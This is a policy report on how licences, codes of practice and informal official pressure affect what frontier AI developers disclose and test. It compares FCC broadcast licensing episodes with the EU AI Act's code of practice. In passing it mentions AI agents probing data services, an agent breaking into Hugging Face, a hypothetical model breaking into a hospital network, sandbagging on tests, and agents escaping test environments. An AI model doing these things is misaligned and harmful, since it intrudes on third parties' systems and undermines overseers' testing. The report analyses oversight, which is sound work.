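# How licensing conditions shape what frontier AI developers publish, disclose and test

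## How a licence can change a developer's conduct

A government can influence what an AI company publishes by banning a statement or by controlling a permit the company needs. Suppose a company wants to publish the sentence "our new model broke into a hospital network during a test". If legislators banned the sentence, the company would know what it may not print and could ask a court whether the ban was lawful. Legislators could instead leave the sentence legal, require a permit to sell the model abroad, and let an official withdraw the permit. The company would then have a reason not to publish, because it might lose the permit. If it stayed silent, nobody would learn whether the official would have withdrawn the permit over the sentence.

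The same power can also draw information out. An official who grants licences only to companies that report their failures may get reports that would not otherwise exist. Which effect is stronger matters a good deal in AI, where only a few self-interested private actors know about the risks, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) complained in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. The best informed are the *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

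### From formal permission to informal request

A *licence* is official permission for an activity. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how US agencies reach decisions, defines the word broadly to cover any permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". Licensing includes suspending, revoking and attaching conditions to that permission, so an agency can influence a company's conduct for as long as the company needs the licence. A *licence condition* is something the company must do to obtain or keep the licence.

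An AI developer could need a licence at different stages. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, separates a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one, because thieves may steal a model before release and companies often use models internally first. It suggests conditions for a development licence such as security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before a new training run, none of which concerns what the model tells a user. *Certified Safe* (2024) goes further with *approval regulation*, under which a company cannot legally sell a product until a regulator has approved it on experimental evidence, as the US aviation regulator does with types of aircraft. The regulator would authorise the training run, set requirements during training, and then check the developer's test results against them. Guha and colleagues doubted that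 a government could run a licensing scheme soon. Such a scheme would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and agreed standards for tests, and it might burden small developers most.

Weaker instruments require less of developers than a licence does. A *code of practice* is a set of written commitments that companies sign, either to show compliance with a law or in place of one. In a *regulator review*, officials examine a model and may or may not have the power to stop its release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, directed agencies to design a review in which officials cannot stop a release. The review applies to a *covered frontier model*, one whose hacking abilities cross a threshold on a classified benchmark. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30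 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.

An informal request, made by telephone or letter with no published terms, comes below that on the scale. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) worried more about such requests than about a voluntary review. They argued that without settled rules, officials will still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case.

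| Instrument | What the developer does | What follows if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Obtains permission before acting | The activity is illegal |
| Licence condition | Meets a term attached to the permission | Officials may limit, suspend or withdraw the permission |
| Code of practice | Signs and keeps written commitments | Depends on whether a law stands behind the code |
| Regulator review | Gives officials access to a model | No legal penalty if the review is voluntary |
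| Informal request | Does what an official asks | No legal penalty |
| Content rule (beside the scale) | Includes or omits particular content | A fine or a court order, with no permit at stake |

A *content rule* governs what a publication or a model's output may or must contain. It can be as formal as any licence, but it applies to the content directly and does not depend on a grant of permission.

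Companies may wait for government permission even when no law requires it, a situation called *de facto licensing*. Commentators dispute whether US practice in 2026 fits the term. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that it does. President Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Both can be right, since the order denies a legal duty and the think tank describes a practice. Lawyers who advise developers considered the risk of informal pressure from the start. The firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates". Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, told clients that they could choose when and how to take part, but could face criticism if they declined and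 their model later harmed national security.

### Publication, incident disclosure and testing

A licence can change what a developer publishes, which failures it discloses, and how it tests a model before releasing it to customers.

Publication includes system cards, safety frameworks, research papers and model weights. A *system card* accompanies a model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A *safety framework* explains how the company will assess and limit severe risks. Model weights are the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model. A licence may encourage some kinds of publication and discourage others. For example, one condition could require a fuller system card, while an export permit could make it risky to release weights.

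An *incident* is an event in which a model or its safeguards fail in a way that causes or could cause serious harm. A developer can disclose an incident to the public or only to officials. A confidential report lets an agency act, but outside researchers, rival developers and perhaps the people affected learn nothing from it. The number of reports to an agency can therefore rise without adding to public knowledge.

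How much *pre-release testing*, the evaluation of a model's abilities and safeguards by its developer or by outsiders, can reveal depends on what the testers look for, who they are and how long they have. *Certified Safe* shows how far these can vary by recounting the history of American drug regulation. In 1937 a manufacturer checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance before selling it. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials to test both whether drugs were safe and whether they worked.

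### What developers did before 2025

Frontier developers published a fair amount, and let outsiders test a fair amount, before anyone required them to. Any claim that a licence changed their conduct has to compare what they did under the licence with what they were already doing voluntarily.

Several companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to have one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already released detailed policies. Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that made the promise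 but had still published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their data, models and customers' use. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Much of the rise came after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which led the companies to make new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. A request from academics with no power over the companies was therefore enough to prompt some disclosure, but not all of it lasted. The average fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had by then revised their indicators and added new companies, but part of the fall occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, revealed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

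Testing by governments was also voluntary. On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the US standards agency. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements had no legal force. They still led to joint tests by the American institute and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers the test of a model that Anthropic released that October, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*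 covers the test of one that OpenAI released in December. In its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, Anthropic told customers about the government test and a separate assessment by METR.

*Certified Safe* notes that in August 2024 the only federal measures on frontier models were reporting requirements, which applied to no existing model because none had used enough computing power to cross the threshold. Requirements for incident disclosure were the least developed. In late 2023, Guha and colleagues were still recommending that the government create a system for reporting harmful AI behaviour.

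### Formal requirement and anticipated reprisal

A licence can move a developer away from this baseline in two ways. The first is a formal requirement, a written condition of the licence that the company meets. The second is *anticipated reprisal*, the expectation that an official will use some other power against a company that displeases them.

When a formal requirement changes developers' conduct, the change should begin around the date the duty takes effect, appear among the companies the rule covers, and go about as far as the rule requires. For example, a developer that files its incident report on the last permitted day, with every required field complete and nothing added, is probably obeying a rule.

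Companies that expect reprisal from officials may act in ways that no rule explains. They may change course soon after an official has punished a rival, go beyond what the law requires, or act where they have no legal duty. The change may fade when the official leaves office. Internal messages and sworn testimony are the best evidence, but they are rare. Silence is even harder to detect, because an observer comparing two published system cards cannot read what a developer cut from the drafts.

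On 26 June 2026, two weeks after a federal export order had forced two Anthropic models off the market, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. This is strong evidence that officials changed the release, but OpenAI's motive for agreeing is less clear. The Center for American Progress treats the export order as an implicit threat behind the request, and the libertarian Cato Institute also sees a high risk of retaliation when governments control products that create expressive content. But the argument that OpenAI agreed out of fear of retaliation rests mainly on the order of events. A company might also accept such a request because it shares the officials' worry about hacking.

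### When disclosure pays

Some simple arithmetic, with invented figures, shows how fear of losing permission can work against candour. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that no outsider knows about, and weighs only its expected losses. It discloses when

q × L < d × (r × L + F)

Here L is the developer's loss if it loses permission, and q is the chance of that happening after it discloses an incident. If it hides the incident, d is the chance that the incident comes out, r is the chance of losing permission if it does, and F is the fine for hiding it.

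Suppose losing permission would cost a developer $200 million (L). If it discloses an incident, its chance of losing permission is 0.3 (q), so the expected cost of disclosure is $60 million. If it hides the incident, its chance of being found out is 0.2 (d), and exposure would bring a $1 million fine (F) and a 0.6 chance of losing permission (r). The expected cost of hiding is therefore 0.2 × ($120 million + $1 million), or $24.2 million. The developer hides the incident, although exposure would double its chance of losing permission compared with disclosure. Disclosure becomes cheaper if d rises to 0.6, which raises the expected cost of hiding to $72.6 million, or if q falls to 0.1, which cuts the expected cost of disclosure to $20 million.

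Harsher punishment has much less effect. With the other figures unchanged, the fine would have to exceed $180 million before the developer disclosed. Even certain loss of permission on exposure (r = 1) would raise the cost of hiding to only $40.2 million, still less than the cost of disclosing. A more valuable licence strengthens the incentive to hide, and doubling L roughly doubles the gap between the two costs. Because L appears in both costs and F is small, the developer discloses roughly when q is less than d × r, and here q is 0.3 while d × r is 0.12.

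Kaplow and Shavell (1991) developed an economic forerunner of this idea in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They showed that someone who has done harm will report it only if the sanction for reporting is no greater than the sanction they would face if examined, multiplied by the chance of examination. An authority that sets the sanction for reporting at exactly that level gets the reports, deters harm as well as it would without self-reporting, and saves the cost of examining those who have reported. In their model, however, offenders know the sanction for reporting in advance, and a licensing official with wide discretion may be unable to promise a specific sanction.

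Environmental regulation offers some practical evidence. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes American companies, most famously the Colorado brewer Coors, that audited themselves, found violations and then paid significant fines for them. In the example's terms, q was too high. Several states responded by shielding audit documents from use in court, and in 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency adopted a policy of incentives for self-policing. Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under that policy if they had recently faced enforcement, which plausibly raised their estimate of d, and if they received immunity, which lowered q. This fits the inequality well, though an industrial plant that reports a breach risks far less than a developer whose main product needs permission.

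The AI literature calls the remedy for a high q *safe harbour*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better with such protection. Outsiders can also raise d. For example, the independent laboratory Transluce found that AI agents had probed public data services in March 2026, and possibly in November 2025 (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026). The earliest previously known activity dated from May.

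The model omits several influences on disclosure. Customers may leave a company that hid a failure or trust one that admitted it, executives may feel morally obliged to disclose, and employees can resign and speak out. The model also assumes that the developer knows about the incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one of four incidents, and that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. Nothing suggests that either company deliberately avoided finding incidents. But when disclosure would harm a developer, it has a reason to search less thoroughly, and penalties for concealment don't apply to incidents it never found.

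## Broadcast licences and self-censorship in the United States

American broadcasters have told courts what they changed while the government held power over their licences, and one lawsuit made their internal memos public. Such evidence is rare for AI developers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants each station a licence, usually for eight years, and at renewal considers whether the station has served the "public interest". It can attach conditions to a licence or revoke it. It can also influence media mergers, because a buyer needs its approval to take over a station's licence.

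Section 326 of the Communications Act of 1934 denies the FCC any power of censorship and forbids it to set a rule or condition that interferes with free speech on the air. Broadcasters have trouble enforcing that ban. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, the trial judge held that anyone who accuses the FCC of breaking section 326 must first complain to the FCC (Ferguson, 1976). Broadcasters who go to court therefore rely mainly on the First Amendment.

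### The 1971 notice on drug lyrics

In March 1971, after complaints about songs that seemed to promote drugs, the FCC issued a notice to radio stations titled *Licensee Responsibility to Review Records Before Their Broadcast*. It required a manager to make reasonable efforts to find out what the lyrics meant before a record went on air, but it banned no songs and left the judgement about each record to the station. Two commissioners added that they hoped to "discourage, if not eliminate" records that glorified drugs. Five weeks later, an FCC bureau gave broadcasters the titles of 22 suspect songs that the Army had picked out.

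Stations circulated the titles as a "do not play" list, and some dropped everything by certain artists, whatever the songs were about. This went well beyond their formal duty to know what a record contained and decide whether to play it. The stations seem to have acted because they feared reprisal, although the court record behind these reports doesn't include a count of the stations involved.

In April the FCC disowned the list and promised no reprisals against stations that played such music, but it repeated that a station could jeopardise its licence by failing to exercise "responsibility". Its chairman, Dean Burch, then told senators that the FCC had not banned drug lyrics. When a senator asked moments later what he would do about a station whose songs promoted drug use, Burch replied that he would probably "vote to take the license away".

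Yale Broadcasting, which ran a radio station, asked the FCC whether its plan for complying was acceptable. The FCC declined to say, and the company sued and lost. Writing for the appeals court in *Yale Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, Wilkey (1973) explained that the FCC had only reminded stations of an existing duty and suggested several ways to meet it. Nobody had lost a licence, and the FCC had recently renewed Yale's. If the FCC ever refused a renewal unfairly, the station could come back to court.

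Chief Judge David Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear the case. In a statement published with Wilkey's opinion, he argued that a threat can change conduct as much as a penalty, so the harm begins when stations alter their programmes to avoid reprisal. He quoted a White House official, Clay Whitehead, who had compared the threat of losing a licence to the sword of Damocles, whose value is that "it hangs, not that it drops". An official who revokes a station's licence has no leverage left over that station. If Whitehead was right, the rarity of revocations is weak evidence that stations feel free, and a court that waits for a revocation may never review the pressure.

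The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that the FCC might move on from song lyrics to comedy programmes and then to news.

### The family viewing hour

In June 1974 a congressional committee ordered the FCC to report by the end of the year on how it would protect children from televised violence and obscenity. The committee hinted at "punitive action" if the agency did nothing. FCC chairman Richard Wiley believed that formal rules would raise serious problems under the First Amendment and section 326, so he pressured the networks informally. Ferguson later reconstructed the campaign from weeks of testimony and hundreds of exhibits.

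Wiley began in October with a speech telling broadcasters that if they did not regulate themselves, the government might have to act "whether you like it or whether I like it". On 22 November he met the heads of the three networks in his office and suggested that the FCC might add questions about sex and violence to its licence-renewal forms. The executives reacted with hostility, and he dropped the idea. When a former commissioner asked him to let public-interest groups observe any further talks, Wiley refused.

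Five days after the meeting, an NBC executive, David Adams, advised the network's president in a memo that a common approach by all the networks would serve NBC better "than driving the matter to regulatory action". NBC already opened its evenings with family programmes, but it had resisted publicly promising to continue because it might want to change its schedule if audiences' tastes changed.

In December *The New York Times* reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. Wiley told NBC's president by telephone that the article was wrong. In the same call he said an official inquiry would follow if the networks and the FCC could not agree.

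CBS proposed a family viewing policy on 30 December, and NBC and ABC had announced their own versions by 8 January. In April 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, wrote the policy into its television code, which barred programmes unsuitable for a family audience from the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. CBS moved the comedy *All in the Family* to a later slot. The FCC had issued no order and maintained that its only action had been to report to Congress.

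Ferguson found that the threat of regulation was a "crucial, necessary, and indispensable cause" of the policy, and that Wiley had threatened a step he himself thought unconstitutional. Ferguson ruled that the FCC had violated both the First Amendment and the law on how agencies make rules. But he did not abolish the family hour, because broadcasters were free to choose it.

Some broadcasters may have wanted the pressure. CBS's president, Arthur Taylor, was worried about violence but reluctant to act alone, because when CBS had improved its children's programmes, children had switched to independent stations showing what CBS had dropped. Pressure on the whole industry solved that problem. Commissioner Quello defended the FCC on similar grounds, arguing that the industry had seen a problem for itself and that "jawboning" was a subjective label. Ferguson accepted that Taylor was partly sincere,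 but found that the rest of the industry would not have moved without Wiley. The NBC memo makes that finding hard to dispute, at least for NBC.

The appeals court nevertheless threw out the judgment, four years after the policy began. Sneed (1979), in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc*, did not dispute what Wiley had done, but was less certain than Ferguson that it had caused the policy or broken the law. He wrote that people praise jawboning as leadership when they like its results and condemn it when they don't. The court sent the writers' and producers' claims against the government to the FCC, the agency they were accusing, to consider first.

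### Jimmy Kimmel and ABC's licences

On 17 September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr discussed on a podcast what the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel had said after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said, adding that companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". ABC suspended the programme that day and brought it back the following week. The FCC had issued no order that a court could review.

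The timing suggests that ABC gave way to Carr, but ABC was also under pressure from owners of local stations that had refused to carry the show. One of them, Nexstar, had its own reason to please the FCC, because it needed the agency's approval to buy a rival, TEGNA. The FCC later approved the deal, but a federal court halted the merger in April 2026. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, complained in *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026) that officials had cleared the deal and the companies had closed it on the same day to avoid judicial review.

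The pressure on ABC became formal on 28 April 2026, when the FCC ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for licence renewal within 30 days. The day before, President Trump had called on the network to fire Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. The licences were not due to expire until between December 2028 and August 2031, according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). ABC argued that the FCC could not lawfully grant renewals so early, and that every other outcome would hurt the network.

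The government gave a different reason for the order. *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the government said the FCC needed information for a discrimination investigation. That investigation, into the diversity policies of ABC's owner, Disney, had begun in March 2025. Carr called the company's answers deficient. ABC said it had handed over more than 13,000 pages.

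ABC changed some of its programming during 2026. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) lists three examples from the lawsuit:

- The talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates for office in the months before the elections.
- ABC put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, on YouTube and kept it off television.
- In July ABC streamed a presidential address online, which it said it would not otherwise have done.

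These accounts come from a company trying to prove it had been harmed, although anyone can check the guest list of *The View*. Disney also told the court that ABC now considers whether the FCC might later hold a political booking against its licences, as Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr’s War On ABC* (2026) reports. But ABC did not give in completely, and kept the July address off its broadcast network even though Trump wanted it shown live. During the speech Trump called for ABC to lose its licences, and Carr then said the FCC would consider the network's decision in its renewal review.

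ABC sued in August. Carr answered that the FCC had made no decision on the licences, as Hearn (2026) reported in *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*. A similar argument had worked against Yale, but on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan rejected it, ruling that ABC would probably succeed in showing retaliation and that an early review begun in retaliation was unlawful whether or not any station lost its licence. The government's lawyer had weakened its case by conceding that the FCC could have subpoenaed the information or fined Disney.

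AliKhan's order stops the early renewal proceedings while the lawsuit continues. She refused to bar the FCC from threatening ABC in other ways, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*. Carr said he would appeal and that the FCC was moving against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts", according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*. Kimmel was still on air and mocking him on 30 November.

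Disney suspended Kimmel in 2025 but sued the FCC in 2026. New management may have changed its response, since Josh D'Amaro became chief executive in March 2026 and has publicly defended the company's editorial independence. The FCC may also have prompted the change by issuing a written order, which put the licences in more danger than a remark on a podcast did but also gave Disney something to challenge in court.

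### Measuring self-censorship

None of these episodes shows how often licensed broadcasters censor themselves. The FCC's *Fairness Doctrine* (1986) comes closer because it reports a general inquiry, completed in 1985, into a rule that required stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The FCC concluded that the rule discouraged stations from covering such issues because coverage exposed them to complaints and demands for airtime. But it relied heavily on testimony from broadcasters, many of whom wanted the rule abolished.

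A better test would compare what one company broadcasts on its licensed stations with what it puts online, where it needs no licence. ABC's handling of the Talarico interview fits the pattern such a test would look for. It released the interview online but not on the stations whose licences the FCC could revoke. One case cannot show how often this happens, and a company may have ordinary commercial reasons for putting a programme online.

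### What carries over to AI developers

The private request is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI developers. Wiley got a new policy without issuing an order, and Carr may have got a suspension the same way. A developer that complies before any order is issued also leaves a court with little to review. Taylor's position at CBS probably has a parallel in AI too. A developer that would like to test its models for longer may fear losing customers to faster rivals and may welcome official pressure that slows everyone down, in which case its compliance would be poor evidence that it feared the regulator.

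Courts have treated broadcast licensees as trustees for the public, partly because only a limited number of stations can broadcast in one area without interfering with each other. One company's AI model does not stop another company from releasing its own, so an official who wanted to supervise what developers publish would need a different justification.

Fixed renewal dates helped ABC. The FCC had hardly departed from its timetable in half a century, so AliKhan could treat the early review as a sign of pretext. Frontier developers release new models every few months. If each release depended on an official's goodwill, the official would have far more opportunities to apply pressure, and developers would find it harder to show that a particular delay was abnormal.

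Unlike a joke on television, an AI model can also be used as a tool, for example to break into a hospital's computers. The government had to defend its review of ABC with a concern about hiring that had little to do with what the network broadcast. An official who delays an AI model may have a real danger to cite, which would make a retaliatory motive harder to prove.

Broadcasting is a poor guide to incident disclosure, because the FCC can learn what a station aired by tuning in, while a developer may be the only one who knows that its model failed. The nearest equivalent to pre-release testing is the 1971 duty to check a record's lyrics before playing it. Some stations responded by dropping artists, which took less effort than checking each song. A developer with a similarly vague duty might withhold a model, or disable one of its abilities, when more testing would have shown that it was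 safe to release.

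## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In 1971, radio stations had a vague duty, and the FCC would not tell them whether their plans for meeting it were good enough. The European Union has also given AI developers broad duties, but since July 2025 it has offered a voluntary code of practice with detailed instructions for meeting them. The law behind the code is binding, and a developer that breaks it risks a large fine.

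### How a voluntary code gained force

The EU's AI Act sets rules for *general-purpose models*, which can serve many purposes. Article 53 requires companies that offer such models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

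The code of practice sets out which tests are good enough and how many days a developer has to report an incident, which Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the third concerns systemic risk. The drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under that chapter, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the number could grow, because the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and hundreds of models may pass that threshold within a few years.

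The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission and a board of national representatives have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company may comply by another route, but it must show that its method is adequate. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. A company that signs therefore knows what the regulator will check and will probably face less suspicion.

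The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement against general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

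Since that date the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to correct a problem. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that the office can also make a company take a model off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

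A developer needs nobody's approval before it releases a model in Europe, so none of this amounts to a licence. But the Commission's power to block access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) resembles the power to suspend a licence, and a developer that depends on European customers has a reason to keep the regulator satisfied, much as a licence holder does.

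### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

Some companies signed the code without much enthusiasm. Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. Mistral and other European companies had asked the EU to delay the Act for two years, and Mistral signed after the Commission declined.

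Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. It must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's requirements on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, he objected that the code left developers unsure of their legal position and demanded more than the Act did.

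Meta had still not signed when enforcement began, although in July 2026 it agreed to a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented that decision as a continuation of labelling work Meta began in 2024. Meta may find it easier to accept a code that covers what it already does.

Article 55 still applies to Meta even though it refused the safety chapter, and would apply even if Meta published a model's weights. The Act relaxes some duties for open models, but that exemption does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. This became more pressing in October 2026, when Meta presented its model Muse Wonder as a match for the leading systems. Meta had not said whether it would release the weights, Constantin (2026)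 wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

### What the regulator receives and what the public receives

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two main documents. The company's safety framework covers all its models. A *model report* applies that framework to one model and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives far more of both documents than the public does.

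| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of its approval inside the company | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Test results | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | A high-level description, on the same condition |
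| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure, with the limits of the safety measures | A high-level description, on the same condition |
| Decision to release | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | No specific requirement |
| Future work | How the company plans to develop the model over the next six months | No specific requirement |

Under the code, a company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could replace a long system card with a few pages of general description and probably still comply.

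Mistral has signed the code but never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. If Mistral has a model that counts as a systemic risk, it should have given the AI Office a framework, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

A signatory must give the AI Office its model report by the day the model goes on the market, but the Office does not have to approve it. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it promptly submits a shorter version with its reasons for going ahead with the release, so the full report can arrive three weeks after customers have started using the model. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

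The code requires a developer to describe in its framework whether and how input from outsiders, "including governments", affects decisions to release a model, and to state in each model report whether outside input informed the decision. These requirements apply even to informal requests from governments. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the US government's request, the public heard about it because OpenAI chose to say so. A developer that quietly changed its plans after a similar request would have to tell the AI Office if it later offered the model in Europe. However, the code lets a company redact its model report where national security law requires it, so an American developer might have to withhold the part about the US government's involvement.

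### Deadlines for reporting incidents

When a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to send the AI Office a first report. This period begins even if the signatory only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
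| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has five times as long to report a death as a failed power grid, so the deadlines aren't ordered by the severity of the harm. The drafters may have set shorter deadlines for harms that can spread while officials wait.

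The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company has done about it. While the incident remains unresolved, the company adds an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

Companies don't have to report near misses separately. They must include patterns of near misses that seem connected to a serious incident in their report on that incident, and they may have to update their model report after a near miss. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment without harming anyone might therefore never appear in an incident report.

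The code also gives developers little protection when they report. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but developers who report are not guaranteed immunity or a lower fine. This does little to reduce q, the chance in the earlier arithmetic that a company loses market access by disclosing. The Commission has done more to raise d, the chance that a hidden incident comes out. It has opened a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

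In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post". The code calls for a report on a serious cyberattack within five days of the company becoming aware of its model's involvement, so OpenAI could have published first and still reported on time. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

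### Required tests and outside evaluators

Every signatory must examine four risks, regardless of what other risks it identifies: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must do a full assessment before release, using tests that at least match the current state of the art.

Under the code, evaluators should push the model as hard as a capable criminal would. They should guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Where appropriate, they should get the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could do if somebody removed the refusals. The drafters considered 20 business days long enough for most evaluations.

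Independent outsiders must test the model as well, which turns what OpenAI and Anthropic had done voluntarily since 2024 into something close to an obligation. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and the company must see no materially different way for it to cause harm.
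- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A model that advances the frontier should rarely qualify for the first exception, since it will usually score higher than its predecessors. The second is easier to abuse because few organisations can test a frontier model, and a company that offered unattractive terms might find none willing to accept them. The company would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, but not to the public.

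Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. This could be the code's most useful provision for the public because it produces information that the developer has not edited.

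The Future of Life Institute (2025) has assessed eight developers against the code's testing requirement, including Meta and three Chinese companies that have not signed it. The code may therefore influence what observers expect even of companies that reject it.

### Claude Mythos as a test case

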